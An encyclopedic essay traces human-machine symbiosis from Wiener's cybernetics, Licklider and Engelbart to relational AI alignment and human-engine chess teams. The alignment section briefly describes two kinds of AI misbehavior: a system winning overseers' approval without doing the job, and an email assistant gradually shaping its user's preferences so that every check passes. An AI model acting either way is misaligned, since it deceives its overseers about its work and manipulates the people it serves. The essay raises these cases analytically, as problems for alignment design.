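# Human-machine symbiosis and the origins of relational AI alignment

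## What symbiosis, control and relational alignment mean

Human-machine symbiosis is the idea that a person and a computer can work on a problem as closely coupled partners, each supplying abilities the other lacks. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, borrowed the biological term for two unlike organisms living in close association to describe a partnership that did not yet exist. The engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, proposed the broader goal of improving people's ability to solve problems by redesigning their tools, language, methods and training together.

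Licklider and Engelbart mostly asked how people could think better with machines. Other writers worried about what a capable machine might do with a badly chosen goal, and the field of AI alignment took up that worry. Most work in the field has tried to give machines the right goals and keep people able to stop them. In the 2020s some authors began to describe alignment as a relationship in which people and AI systems both adjust. This sounds much like symbiosis, but whether it is the same idea and whether it would make anyone safer are separate questions, and both depend on the older concept of feedback.

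### Feedback and cybernetics

Feedback is the use of a system's results to correct its next action. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heat on when the room is at 17 and off when it reaches 21. A heater on a timer has no feedback, so it runs for the same two hours on a mild day as on a freezing one.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, described feedback as controlling a machine based on its "actual performance rather than its expected performance". In his example, an elevator's outer door should open only when the car has arrived, because a passenger could step into an empty shaft if the door opened when the car was merely due.

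Let X be the input, and let the motor multiply whatever reaches it by A. If the feedback loop subtracts a fraction λ of the output from the input, the output settles at AX/(1 + λA). Wiener derives this formula for the general case in *Cybernetics*. With A = 100 and λ = 0.1, one unit of input gives about 9.1 units of output. If cold grease halves the motor's strength, so that A = 50, the output falls to about 8.3. Without feedback, it would have fallen from 100 to 50. The feedback makes the output much smaller but also much steadier.

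Feedback can also go wrong. A correction that is too strong or too late overshoots, the next one overshoots the other way, and the swings may grow until the system breaks down. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow suspected that human movement works by feedback, since nobody picks up a pencil by deciding which muscles to contract. If they were right, some patients ought to show the same fault. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, who at once named purpose tremor, a condition that often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, in which a patient reaching for an object overshoots and begins to oscillate. The anecdote is Wiener's own, and one illness is weak evidence for a theory of the nervous system, although he and Bigelow had predicted the fault before they knew that such a condition existed.

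The philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, traces the start of cybernetics to the Second World War, when Wiener and his colleagues were working on an antiaircraft cannon. Such a system usually included a human gun-pointer, and Wiener wanted to describe that person's characteristics mathematically along with the machine's, so people were part of the loop from the beginning. He adapted the field's name from the Greek word for steersman, and in 1948 he defined cybernetics as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. MIT Libraries' *Year 88* (2011) traces the words "cyborg" and "cyberspace" to his work.

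In Wiener's sense, control belongs with communication because an order is a message, and whoever gives it needs a message back. For example, a railway signalman pulls a lever to move a switch, but the switch may be frozen in place, so each one has an indicator in the signal tower that shows its actual position. Wiener also applied this idea to society. In the first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he protested against organizations in which all orders come from above and none return.

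Communication therefore runs in both directions, but it is asymmetric. The signalman learns the switch's position, and nothing about the switch changes his goal. Later cyberneticians dropped this asymmetry in second-order cybernetics, which studies systems that include their observer, so that observer and observed change each other.

### Alignment, and two ways of understanding it

AI alignment is the problem of making sure that an AI system produces the outcomes its creator or user intends, without undesirable side effects. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) take that definition from earlier work and describe several things "intends" could mean. A system might do what a person instructs, what she means, what her behavior shows she prefers, what she would want if she were rational and informed, what is actually good for her, or what people morally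 ought to do. These goals can easily conflict. For example, someone who orders cigarettes has given an instruction and revealed a preference, but has probably acted against her own interest. Shen and colleagues settle on human values as the goal, but grant that it is still hard to say which values, and who should choose them.

In the control framing, safety depends on giving a machine the right goals or keeping the power to correct and stop it. Wiener expressed the worry behind this view in 1960, when he warned that people had better be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Shen and colleagues describe two ways that giving a machine the right goals can fail. Designers may specify the goal badly, for example by rewarding a system for its overseers' approval, which it may win without doing the job. Or they may specify the goal well, but the trained system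 may not reliably adopt it. Researchers call the first problem outer alignment and the second inner alignment. The power to stop the machine gives people some protection if either problem occurs.

Relational alignment is a family of views that treat alignment as a property of a continuing relationship in which people and AI both adjust. Shen and colleagues proposed one version, "bidirectional" alignment, after reviewing over 400 papers, most of them from January 2019 to January 2024, and concluding that research often treats alignment as static and one-way. Their version keeps the usual work of fitting AI to people and adds a second process, in which people learn to understand, criticize, work with and adapt to AI. People keep their authority, and Shen and colleagues want users to be able to spot and forbid risky behavior in a deployed system.

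Suppose a user tells an AI assistant, "Answer my email for me from now on." A designer who frames the problem as one of control wants to determine what the user intends and limit what can go wrong. The designer asks which correspondents the user means and whether the assistant may accept invitations or promise money. At first, the assistant holds its drafts for the user's approval. It also keeps a record of everything it sends and stops when the user tells it to. The design succeeds if the replies are the ones the user would have wanted.

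A relational designer might build all of those safeguards, but would also expect the user's request to change. After a month, she may notice that she has lost touch with her sister, whose letters she no longer reads, and start handling them herself again. She learns which drafts she can trust. The assistant shows her how it has been sorting her mail and asks whether the arrangement still suits her. Success depends on how the two continue to work together, which a list of her wishes on the first day could not have settled.

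Both designs use feedback. In the control framing the user corrects the assistant, and on the relational view the assistant also corrects the user. But if the design allows the user's wishes to change, the assistant may be what changes them. If it gradually accustomed her to quick, bland replies, she would become easier to satisfy, and every monthly check would come out well. Shen and colleagues list a version of this problem themselves, noting that preferences adapt to circumstances and are therefore a poor guide to what people really want or deserve. A supporter of the relational view can fairly answer that her wishes will shift with use in any case, and that a design tied to the first day's wishes will miss the change, but a relational account still needs some way to tell adjustment from manipulation.

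### Agency and goals

It is useful to ask how much agency each writer in this history gives the machine and who sets the goals.

Agency here means the capacity to select actions that serve a goal as conditions change. The dancing figures on a music box, Wiener's example of the older automata, have none because the mechanism fixes their pattern in advance. A thermostat has a little. A machine that revises its whole way of acting based on experience has much more, and Wiener treated this revision as a higher order of feedback that may look like learning. He thought that whether to call any such machine alive was a matter of words, and the question of agency does not depend on it.

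The two questions can have different answers for the same machine. A chess program selects its own moves but has no part in deciding that the aim is to win. Licklider wanted computers to help with decisions without depending on a rigid program, yet he left the goals to people, at least in the early years. Conversely, a crude program that plays whichever songs a listener skips least has very little agency but may still change what the listener likes.

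### Timeline, 1945 to 2026

- 1945: Vannevar Bush publishes "As We May Think", an essay that imagines a desk-sized device for storing and linking a person's records.
- 1948: Wiener publishes *Cybernetics*.
- 1956: W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cybernetician, argues in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that people can amplify intelligence much as they amplify physical power.
- 1960: Licklider proposes man-computer symbiosis.
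- 1962: Engelbart sets out his augmentation program.
- 1965: I. J. Good, a British statistician, predicts an "intelligence explosion" once machines can design better machines.
- 1975–76: Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician, publishes his main books on conversation theory, an account of how two participants reach and test a shared understanding.
- 1983: Erik Hollnagel and David Woods propose that engineers analyze people and machines together as one cognitive system.
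- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, forecasts intelligence beyond the human level within thirty years.
- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, on how people might keep control of machines far more capable than themselves.
- 2022: The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman publishes *Human-Centered AI*, a case for combining high automation with high human control.
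- 2024–2026: Shen and colleagues and other relational authors describe alignment as a process of mutual adjustment.

### What the evidence can show

These people left different kinds of evidence, which support different claims. A founding text shows what its author proposed and took for granted. Later readers can check its forecasts if the author gave dates. An early machine proves that it could be built and that it worked for someone, often its builders, who tend to be more patient than other users.

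Field studies record what happens in real cockpits and control rooms, including things nobody thought to test. But observers cannot rerun the same shift without the automation, so causes stay uncertain. Controlled experiments are much better at establishing causes. Experimenters can compare people alone, machines alone and the two together to see whether the partnership does better than either alone. However, the tasks are usually short and the partners new to each other, which is a weakness when testing theories about long relationships. Studies of AI agents at work come closer to present conditions, though the company reporting the results may also sell the agent.

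Bidirectional alignment is a design framework, which means it is a proposal for what to build. The literature review behind it provides evidence about what researchers do. Shen and colleagues found, for instance, that alignment work often overlooks values such as loyalty and environmental protection. The review cannot show that the framework makes any system safer. Theoretical arguments can apply to machines that nobody has built yet, but their conclusions are only as reliable as their premises.

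### Influence and resemblance

Early and recent authors often sound alike, but that alone does not establish that one drew on the other. Evidence such as a citation or a letter can document influence. In *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, Engelbart (1962) asked Bush for permission to quote "As We May Think" at length in the report he was then writing, which shows that he had read it.

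Other cases lack such a trace. Wiener believed he had invented the word "cybernetics" and later found out that Ampère had used it for political science in the early nineteenth century. He also recalled that R. A. Fisher, Claude Shannon and he had the idea of measuring information statistically at about the same time, from work on three different problems. Bynum finds striking similarities between Wiener's account of human action and Aristotle's, but says there is no evidence that Wiener drew on Aristotle.

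Shen and colleagues quote Wiener's 1960 warning as an early description of the alignment problem, which documents a link to his work. But the warning is about getting the machine's purpose right, which belongs to the control framing. When they argue that people and technology change together, they quote Dautenhahn and colleagues. Their two-way process may resemble Licklider's partnership, but a claim that it derives from his work would need a separate citation.

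If authors sixty years apart, working with very different machines, reached the same view independently, that is some evidence that they noticed something real about people and computers. If the later authors had read the earlier ones, their agreement mostly shows that the idea lasted.

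## The founding texts: Licklider and Engelbart on the machine's role

Licklider opened his 1960 paper with the example of a fig tree and a wasp to explain what he meant by symbiosis. The tree cannot reproduce unless that one species of wasp pollinates it, and the wasp's larvae live inside the tree's ovary, which is their only source of food.

The fig and the wasp are different, and each needs the other. Licklider based his argument mostly on the differences between people and computers. People are slow and make errors, but their nervous systems do many things at once, and they can change their plans when they learn something new. The computers of 1960 were fast and accurate, but they could perform only one or a few elementary operations at a time and could not depart from their programs. He thought partners with such different strengths could supplement each other. Mutual need is harder to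 find in his paper, since a scientist in 1960 could think without a computer, though slowly. The analogy also doesn't imply that either partner ranks above the other, because neither the fig nor the wasp is in charge.

### Licklider's two aims

Licklider wanted computers to help people formulate problems. Computers of the time solved problems that somebody had already stated in full. Their programs could branch on intermediate results, but the programmer had to foresee every branch, and the work stopped if something unforeseen came up. Licklider granted that anyone able to think a problem through in advance could do without symbiosis. But some problems are very hard to think through that way, and some are impossible even to state without a computer's help. He expected people to do better on these by trial and error, guided by intuition, while the computer exposed flaws in their reasoning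 or revealed unexpected turns in the solution. For example, an engineer might suspect that wind makes a bridge sway, sketch a rough model on the screen, and find that the modeled bridge hardly moves. She could then ask a better question, perhaps whether traffic makes it sway.

His other aim was to let people think with computers in real time. He imagined someone trying to direct a battle with the computers of 1960. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer. The commander gets 20 feet of paper covered in numbers, which only suggest a tactic to try in a simulation, and by then the battle is over. The calculation takes less than a minute of that week, so a faster processor would hardly help. Licklider asked for shared machines, better displays and languages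 closer to the user's own. He thought a military commander would need these because he might have only ten minutes for a critical decision, while a corporation president had time for briefings and would take up symbiosis only as a hobby.

### Between extension and automation

Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two existing ways of combining people with machines. One was the "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from J. D. North, who had written about the idea at a British aircraft company. In such a system the machine extends the operator's arm or eye, and the operator supplies "the initiative, the direction, the integration, and the criterion". A crane and its driver would be an example.

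Automation had since produced the reverse. In some large computer-centered control systems, the remaining operators mostly did what the designers could not automate, and they were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it. Licklider guessed that North might call these systems "humanly extended machines". He called them semi-automatic, meaning that their designers had wanted full automation and fallen short. The attendant who clears errors at a row of self-service checkouts has a similar job today.

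Licklider counted himself among the enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, which would do the thinking without people. To avoid arguing with the others, he conceded that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, after a fairly long period of partnership between people and computers.

The boundary between symbiosis and mechanical extension is less clear than Licklider made it sound. The operator of a mechanically extended system supplies the initiative, the direction, the integration and the criteria. Under the division of labor Licklider proposed, people would still set the goals, guide the general line of thought and define the criteria, which leaves only the integration for the partners to share. A symbiotic computer therefore has hardly any more authority than a crane, and differs from it mainly by taking part in the thinking, for instance by testing an idea or exposing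 a flaw.

### Who does what in the partnership

Licklider assigned these jobs:

| People | Computer |
|---|---|
| Set the goals and supply the motivation, "at least in the early years" | Turns hypotheses into testable models and tests them against data |
| Form hypotheses, ask questions, think of mechanisms and models | Answers questions, simulates the models and displays the results |
| Define the criteria, judge the computer's contributions and guide the line of thought | Carries out the routine clerical work between decisions, such as plotting graphs |
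| Handle very improbable situations and fill gaps where no routine applies | Makes elementary evaluations of proposed actions when the data support a formal statistical analysis |
| Take the lead in diagnosis, pattern-matching and recognizing what is relevant | Does what it profitably can in these areas, with a "clearly secondary status" |

Licklider assigned rare situations to people and considered handling them one of their most important jobs. Each situation may be very improbable, but there are often so many that their combined probability is too large to neglect. If a plant can fail in 1,000 independent ways, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance on a given day, something will go wrong on nearly one day in ten.

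Licklider assigned the computer more than arithmetic. He imagined a person and a computer both finding relevant precedents, and the computer then suggesting a course of action that agreed with the person's intuitive judgment. He did not think this far-fetched, because theorem-proving programs already looked up precedents and the SAGE air-defense system suggested courses of action. In such cases, he thought, an analyst would have trouble separating the person's contribution from the computer's.

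He also expected computers to gain some initiative. Computers had to be given every step, whereas people are usually given a goal and left to find the route, as when someone travels from Boston to Los Angeles without a detailed specification of the whole trip. Licklider saw two ways to bring computers closer to this. Programs might learn to devise their own procedures for reaching a stated goal, although this work had so far achieved only "demonstration in principle". Or programmers might write many small routines that a user could call by name and string together. He thought the routines would come sooner and complained that researchers had neglected them. In both cases a person still sets the goal. Licklider did not say who would set the goals after the early years, though his concession to artificial intelligence suggests that machines might.

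### Engelbart's H-LAM/T system

Engelbart began with what already multiplies people's abilities. Someone who grew up far from cars may have the same senses and muscles as a city driver, but could not drive through traffic. The driver has learned to organize small abilities into larger ones, and Engelbart sorted the means of doing so into four kinds:

- Artifacts are physical objects that people use for comfort or for handling materials and symbols.
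- Language covers the concepts into which a person divides up the world, and the symbols attached to them.
- Methodology is the set of methods, procedures and strategies with which a person organizes problem-solving.
- Training brings the person's skill with the other three to the point where they are of practical use.

Engelbart called a person and the means he works with an H-LAM/T system, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. A computer is one of the artifacts, in the same category as a pencil or a card file. Engelbart wanted engineers to improve the system as a whole, because a change in one part may be worth little until the others change with it. For example, an office that buys computers but keeps its old procedures and habits has changed only the artifacts.

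Within the system, every process consists of smaller ones. Pencil strokes make up letters, and writing a memo involves planning, composing, copying and distributing it. Writing the memo may be one step in organizing a committee. Some of these processes take place entirely in the person and some entirely in the artifact, but much ordinary work combines the two. The system also needs a way to choose and order its processes, which Engelbart called the executive capability. He placed the methodology there. He called the whole structure a capability hierarchy.

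Engelbart's main illustration is an imaginary writing machine, a fast electric typewriter that puts an invisible code into the ink of each character it prints. When the writer runs a pencil-shaped stylus along a typed line, the machine reads the codes and types the same words again. It stores what it has read, so she can move the stylus faster than the machine types and let it catch up while she thinks.

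At the lowest level the machine only saves retyping, but easy copying also changes how the writer composes, because she can assemble a trial draft from pieces of old ones and type only the new passages. She can write down her first thoughts in any order and sort them out later, which lets her follow more complicated lines of thought. An easily updated record also makes it practical to keep special files that she both draws on and adds to as she works, and these files make still more complex procedures possible. Changes at higher levels can also affect lower ones, since a new way of working may require some simple ability she had no use for before.

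Engelbart expected computer aids to start a self-reinforcing cycle, in which better ways of handling symbols would help people form better concepts, and better concepts would help them organize more powerful ways of handling symbols. He thought that most people who considered such aids pictured only the first improvement. His argument doesn't show that each round would bring as much as the last, and the writing machine was imaginary. Engelbart (1963) acknowledged these limits in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, where he called the framework tentative and asked for experiments to measure the gains, "if any".

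### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

Engelbart called his goal "intelligence amplification" and credited the term to Ashby, whose own goal was bolder. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) wanted to build machines that solve problems beyond the human intellect. Intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200, so he saw little hope in waiting for a genius. He supposed that the Romans, when they needed more power, had sometimes thought of breeding stronger slaves, but the steam engine turned out to be the solution. A modern workman had a thousand horsepower available, though his muscles supplied only about a tenth of one. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, ten thousand to one, would give an ordinary person an IQ of a million. That number means little, because IQ scores do not multiply like horsepower, but it shows how ambitious Ashby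 was.

Ashby treated intelligence as appropriate selection. Producing ideas is easy, since any random source will eventually produce every answer and every error. A child who doodles mathematical symbols might write cos²x + sin²x = 1, but she could just as easily write that the sum is 2. Once she has some experience of mathematics, she writes fewer equations, and a larger share of them are right.

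Ashby used the example of a stoker to answer the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer. The stoker keeps all the wheels of a factory turning by shovelling coal into a furnace. He supplies a little energy by lifting the coal, which supplies much more when it burns. Energy is conserved at both stages, yet the stoker controls far more power than his muscles produce.

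Selection can work the same way. Suppose Ashby needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which information theory counts as one bit of selection because there were two possibilities. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. She has therefore done most of the work of selecting the number that Ashby's choice determined. Likewise, people could choose a few conditions for an economy, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and a family income of at least £500 a year, and leave the machine to find a social organization that meets them.

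The machine does this by continuing to change until the conditions hold. Ashby described a small working example, the homeostat, in which four boxes of components acted on one another and moved four needles. Whenever the needles failed to stay at the center, a separate part of the device changed the settings in the boxes, drawing on about 300,000 combinations taken from a table of random numbers. The changes stopped when the needles were stable. Ashby had not foreseen which combinations would work, so the device made selections that he had not made, though keeping four needles centered is a much simpler task than running an economy.

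The main difficulty is time. Suppose a problem has 1,000 parts with 100 possible settings each. A machine that must test every combination has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ to try, which is too many at any conceivable speed. If it can settle each part separately, it needs only 100 × 1,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby thought that social and economic systems often break up into separable parts, but he acknowledged that nobody had adequately explored the question. His hope for solving such problems depends heavily on the answer. In a later introduction to the paper, in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, an editor notes that artificial intelligence researchers came to use the basic process very often.

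In Ashby's amplifier, the machine has the superior intelligence, whereas Engelbart thought intelligence came from organization. His group at first treated "intelligence amplifier" as a joke and rejected the term, because they hoped only to match existing human intelligence better to the problems people face. He came to accept it after asking where a computer's apparent intelligence resides. A programmer can break a sophisticated program into simpler instructions, and an engineer can break the hardware into circuits and transistors, but neither will find a part that contains the intelligence. Engelbart concluded that it comes from the way the parts are organized. He used the biologists' word "synergism" for parts that achieve more together than the sum of what they do separately, and believed that human intelligence arises from nerve cells in the same way.

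Engelbart held that language, artifacts, methods and training amplify a person's intelligence by organizing it at a higher level. The amplified intelligence belongs to the whole H-LAM/T system, while the person's native intelligence stays the same. He asked only that the system show more intelligence than an unaided person, a test that almost any useful tool passes. In 1962 he had little reason to ask whether a person and machine together could also outperform the machine alone, a harder test that later experimenters would apply.

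### Agency, goals and mutual change

Ashby gave the machine the most agency, since it finds a solution nobody foresaw. Licklider's computer may suggest actions and may one day devise its own procedures. Engelbart's proposals required much less agency. He imagined an architect designing a building at a screen, with a computer he called the architect's "clerk". The architect asks whether the windows will dazzle drivers, and the clerk calculates that one of them will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Elsewhere he described a shared computer as a "fast and agile helper" running between several "masters". He also wanted computers to help with high-level work such as planning and supervising, and to catch some of the inconsistencies in a person's concepts. But he wrote in 1963 that research could begin without waiting for more "intelligent" machines.

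All three left the goals to people. Engelbart's list of the roles a person plays at one time or another in an H-LAM/T system includes policy maker, goal setter, clerk, janitor and proprietor "(or at least a major stockholder)".

They differ more over how the partners change. Licklider expected modest adjustments. Engineers would bring programming languages closer to human speech, and users would quickly learn to print letters that the computer could read. Engelbart expected people to change a great deal. He suggested that how people handle symbols outside their heads affects their language and their ability to think, and he tried out a worse writing tool by tying a pencil to a brick. In the 1963 version he imagined a pocket device that finds any dictionary definition in under three seconds, and asked how vocabularies would grow and what schools would teach if everyone carried one.

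Engelbart also wanted people to be able to fit their tools and methods to their own abilities. This comes closer than anything in Licklider's paper to the mutual adjustment that relational accounts of alignment describe. But the computer in Engelbart's framework does not learn about its user on its own or question what she wants. People direct the changes on both sides by redesigning the machine and retraining themselves.

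### Colleague or tool?

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) gives a common reading of the two texts, in which Licklider proposed a "co-equal" partner, Engelbart proposed a tool, and their disagreement split the field from the start. Tong traces Engelbart's side forward to Shneiderman's "supertool".

Tong's claim that Engelbart worked "independently" can be only partly true. Engelbart's 1962 report credits Licklider with coining "man-computer symbiosis" and making the most general clear case for the modern computer, so Engelbart knew the paper when he published his framework. But he had also kept his notes for eight years on cards with notched edges, one small thought to a card. When he tried to write a project memo from them, he found he needed an easy way to copy words between cards and to link one card to another. His interest in the problem therefore goes back to well before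 1960, even if he later drew on Licklider's paper.

Licklider's text supports the word "colleague" well. He wanted people to think with a computer as they would with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own". He also compared sharing a display with a computer to working with another engineer who was a precise draftsman and a lightning calculator. Both passages are about how closely the person and the computer work together. The first comes right after his example of a battle that ends before the printout is of any use, and the second is about drawing and writing on the same surface. He doesn't say in either passage that the partners have equal standing, and colleagues often don't. For example, a senior surgeon and a trainee are colleagues, but only the senior surgeon decides whether to operate.

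The rest of the paper counts against equality. People make the "leading" contributions and judge the computer's. The computer is secondary in diagnosis and in recognizing what is relevant, where an equal partner would surely have a full say. Tong's summary of the division of labor lists the human tasks but omits the computer's secondary status. "Co-equal" could mean equally necessary, as the fig and the wasp are to each other in the opening analogy, but Tong also attributes agency and a part in decision-making to the colleague. In Licklider's scheme, the computer offers suggestions and elementary evaluations. If people lead at first and machines dominate in the distant future, the two may be equals at some point in between, but Licklider did not describe such a stage.

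"Tool" suits Engelbart better, since he described the computer as a tool for an individual's personal use, but the word leaves out much of what he proposed. People usually expect a tool to help them do a job they already understand, but Engelbart expected computers to change how people understand their jobs. Tong allows for some of this by also calling the computer a "system component" and describing H-LAM/T as a system that a person inhabits.

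Licklider and Engelbart therefore differed much less over the machine's role than the labels "partner" and "tool" suggest. Licklider described the computer's routine work as "clerical", and Engelbart called his computer a clerk. They disagreed more about how the user would change and how long people would choose the goals. Engelbart expected the computer to transform its user's language and methods, and he set no time limit on human control of the goals. Licklider said less about transforming the user, and he promised human control only for the early years.

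## The forecast that machines would outgrow their partners

Licklider expected the partnership he proposed to last only until machines came to dominate thinking. He predicted "a fairly long interim" before then, in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances.

### Five years to build and fifteen to use

Licklider based his estimate of how long the interim would last on a forecast by a group that had studied future research for the Air Force. The group did not expect machines alone to do much thinking or problem-solving of military significance until 1980. Writing in 1960, Licklider allowed "say, five years" to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, then added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He thought those years should be intellectually the most creative and exciting in human history.

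Taken literally, Licklider's schedule has symbiosis arriving in 1965 and the interim ending somewhere between 1975 and 2465, a range so wide that hardly any event could refute it. The schedule also fits badly with another forecast in the same paper. Licklider expected a "thinking center", a computerized library that many users would reach over leased lines, in ten or fifteen years. That would be five or ten years after symbiosis was supposed to be ready.

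Another problem is that the Air Force group estimated when machines would be able to do a great deal of military problem-solving alone, while Licklider used its estimate as the date when partnership would stop being useful. Those dates could be decades apart, because a machine that can work alone might still do better with an officer's help. Later evidence can still test the order he expected, in which people and computers together do best for a while and computers alone do best afterwards.

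### If partnership is only a stage

If Licklider was right that machines would eventually outgrow their human partners, better results are only a temporary reason to keep people involved. A hospital might have a doctor check a program's diagnoses because the two together make fewer errors. Once the program does as well alone, the hospital has to drop the doctor or find another reason for the check. People who want to keep choosing the goals would also do well to arrange this while machines still depend on their help. The intelligence explosion Good predicted would leave them little time.

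Engelbart's framework has no such end date. In 1963 he defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, to "gain comprehension to suit his particular needs", and to derive solutions. He was comparing a person with the aid to the same person without it, so a machine that solves the problem better by itself does not end the project. The person can still gain from the machine as long as she wants to understand the problem. However, the definition does not guarantee that her understanding will affect what happens.

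People who argue about machines outgrowing their partners often merge three claims:

- **Machines surpass people at a task.** The best machine working alone beats the best person working alone.
- **People add nothing to the pair.** A person and a machine together do no better than the machine alone. Later experimenters use the word synergy for a pair's advantage over its better member.
- **People lose the authority to set goals.** Someone or something else decides what the work is for.

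Licklider conceded that machines would eventually surpass people. The period of partnership he described would end when people no longer contributed anything to it. His remark that people would set the goals "at least in the early years" is about who has authority. He did not say whether he expected all these changes to happen at the same time.

### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess has the best long record, because every game has a definite result and the same players have competed with and without computers. In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world champion that year, played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. He narrowly defeated IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) says that such contests held little interest after 2004, because the machines had become too strong. Machines therefore surpassed people at chess between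 about 1997 and 2004.

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with a computer assisting each player. Kasparov called the format Advanced Chess. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov said the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculation by catching tactical mistakes. In *Chess*, a column in *The Independent*, Polhill (1998) called the match an "utterly futile exercise" and praised only the five-minute playoff, in which neither player had time to use a laptop. Six games are a small sample, but they suggest that computers can narrow the gap between two players. Because both players had computers, the match did not test whether a human and a computer together can beat a computer alone.

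A 2005 "freestyle" tournament on the website Playchess, open to any combination of people and computers, tested that. The favorites included two Hydra machines with 16 and 32 processors and special chess hardware, but ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that neither got past the main section. With four entrants left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

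Four days later two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their American ratings as 1685 and 1398, roughly ordinary club level. They used three computers, and in the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and his strong colleague 2.5 to 1.5.

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three candidate moves or fewer, each explored different lines, and then they compared how different chess programs, or engines, evaluated the promising ones. They had studied how each engine evaluated certain kinds of position. In the game that decided the final, almost every engine rated a small pawn move best at move 23. Cramton and Stephen moved their queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to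 displace his own queen before he could advance his center pawns. To prepare, Stephen had tried out ideas in that opening in hundreds of computer games, and he had found the surprising sixteenth move in an old correspondence game.

Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good process can beat both a strong computer and strong players with a worse process. The tournament is consistent with that, but it was one event. The winners admitted that they were probably losing at one point in an earlier match, and we can't tell from their result whether they won because of a good process, good preparation or luck.

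### When people stopped adding strength

Engines playing alone soon did better. In 2007, the engine Rybka, running on 32 processors without a human partner, came first in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament in the freestyle series, as the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*. He later judged that human-machine teams had still come out ahead over the whole series, which ended in 2008, especially when they knew their opponents in advance and could prepare.

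The statistical study *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* makes their lead less certain. It used the engine Stockfish 4 to analyze 850 performances by freestyle entrants and about as many by engines from the same years. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often the moves matched Stockfish's choices, but they did slightly worse than the engines when performances were ranked by the size of the errors. Most of the engines' success in the error ranking came from one series of matches, some of which allowed more time than the freestyle events. Measuring errors with Stockfish also means that a human idea too deep for the engine counts as an error.

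The most useful figures come from Nickel (2014), *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, an interim report on a tournament he directed. Thirty entrants played each other online, and in each round they could work with their engines or leave an engine to play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, human-engine teams had played 96 games against engines playing alone. They had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5.

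The teams had played White more often, which is an advantage, but correcting for that only lowers their share of the points from about 56 percent to 54. A bigger problem is that only 37 games were decisive, and a fair coin tossed 37 times gives a split at least as uneven as 24 to 13 about one time in ten. Hardware also mattered, since entrants usually analyzed on two computers and a team may have beaten an engine partly by having more machines. One privately built engine ran on very powerful hardware, and in 30 games against it the teams won four, lost four and drew 22.

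According to Nickel, people still helped by deciding how long to analyze a position, choosing between moves the engines rated equal, and noticing when engines disagreed. They also lost time and made operating errors. In one game, a player spent three and a half minutes on a critical move and settled for a drawn endgame because his engines also rated the alternative as a draw. Later tests showed the alternative was winning. Stockfish needed about three minutes to find it, while Houdini, another leading engine, ran for 80 minutes before its analysis showed any sign of it. The player could have gained a lot by picking the right engine and leaving it to run.

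The international federation for correspondence chess lets players use engines, and games last for months or years, so people have plenty of time to contribute. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two wins, one of them due to a clerical error. If his opponent made the error, human involvement hurt the opponent's side in that game.

Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, described older games he had won by looking further ahead than the engines. In one, the engines recommended a move that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame, and he found another that led to a winning one. He thought neural-network engines had changed everything within about two years. His "remaining main human hope" was slow maneuvering in blocked positions. He had tried it in the championship, where he took 37 moves to lure a single pawn one square forward. The next step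 would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw. He changed his plan, but the game still ended in a draw.

The next final had 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten wins followed the sudden death of one player (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten people shared the title. More than half the games of the following final had finished by August 2026, and every finished game was a draw (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

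If every game is a draw, no player's contribution is deciding any of them. Some players may still be steering their engines away from losses, and the draws can't rule this out because no engine plays alone in these finals. Chess may also be a draw when both sides play well enough, in which case nobody can add anything.

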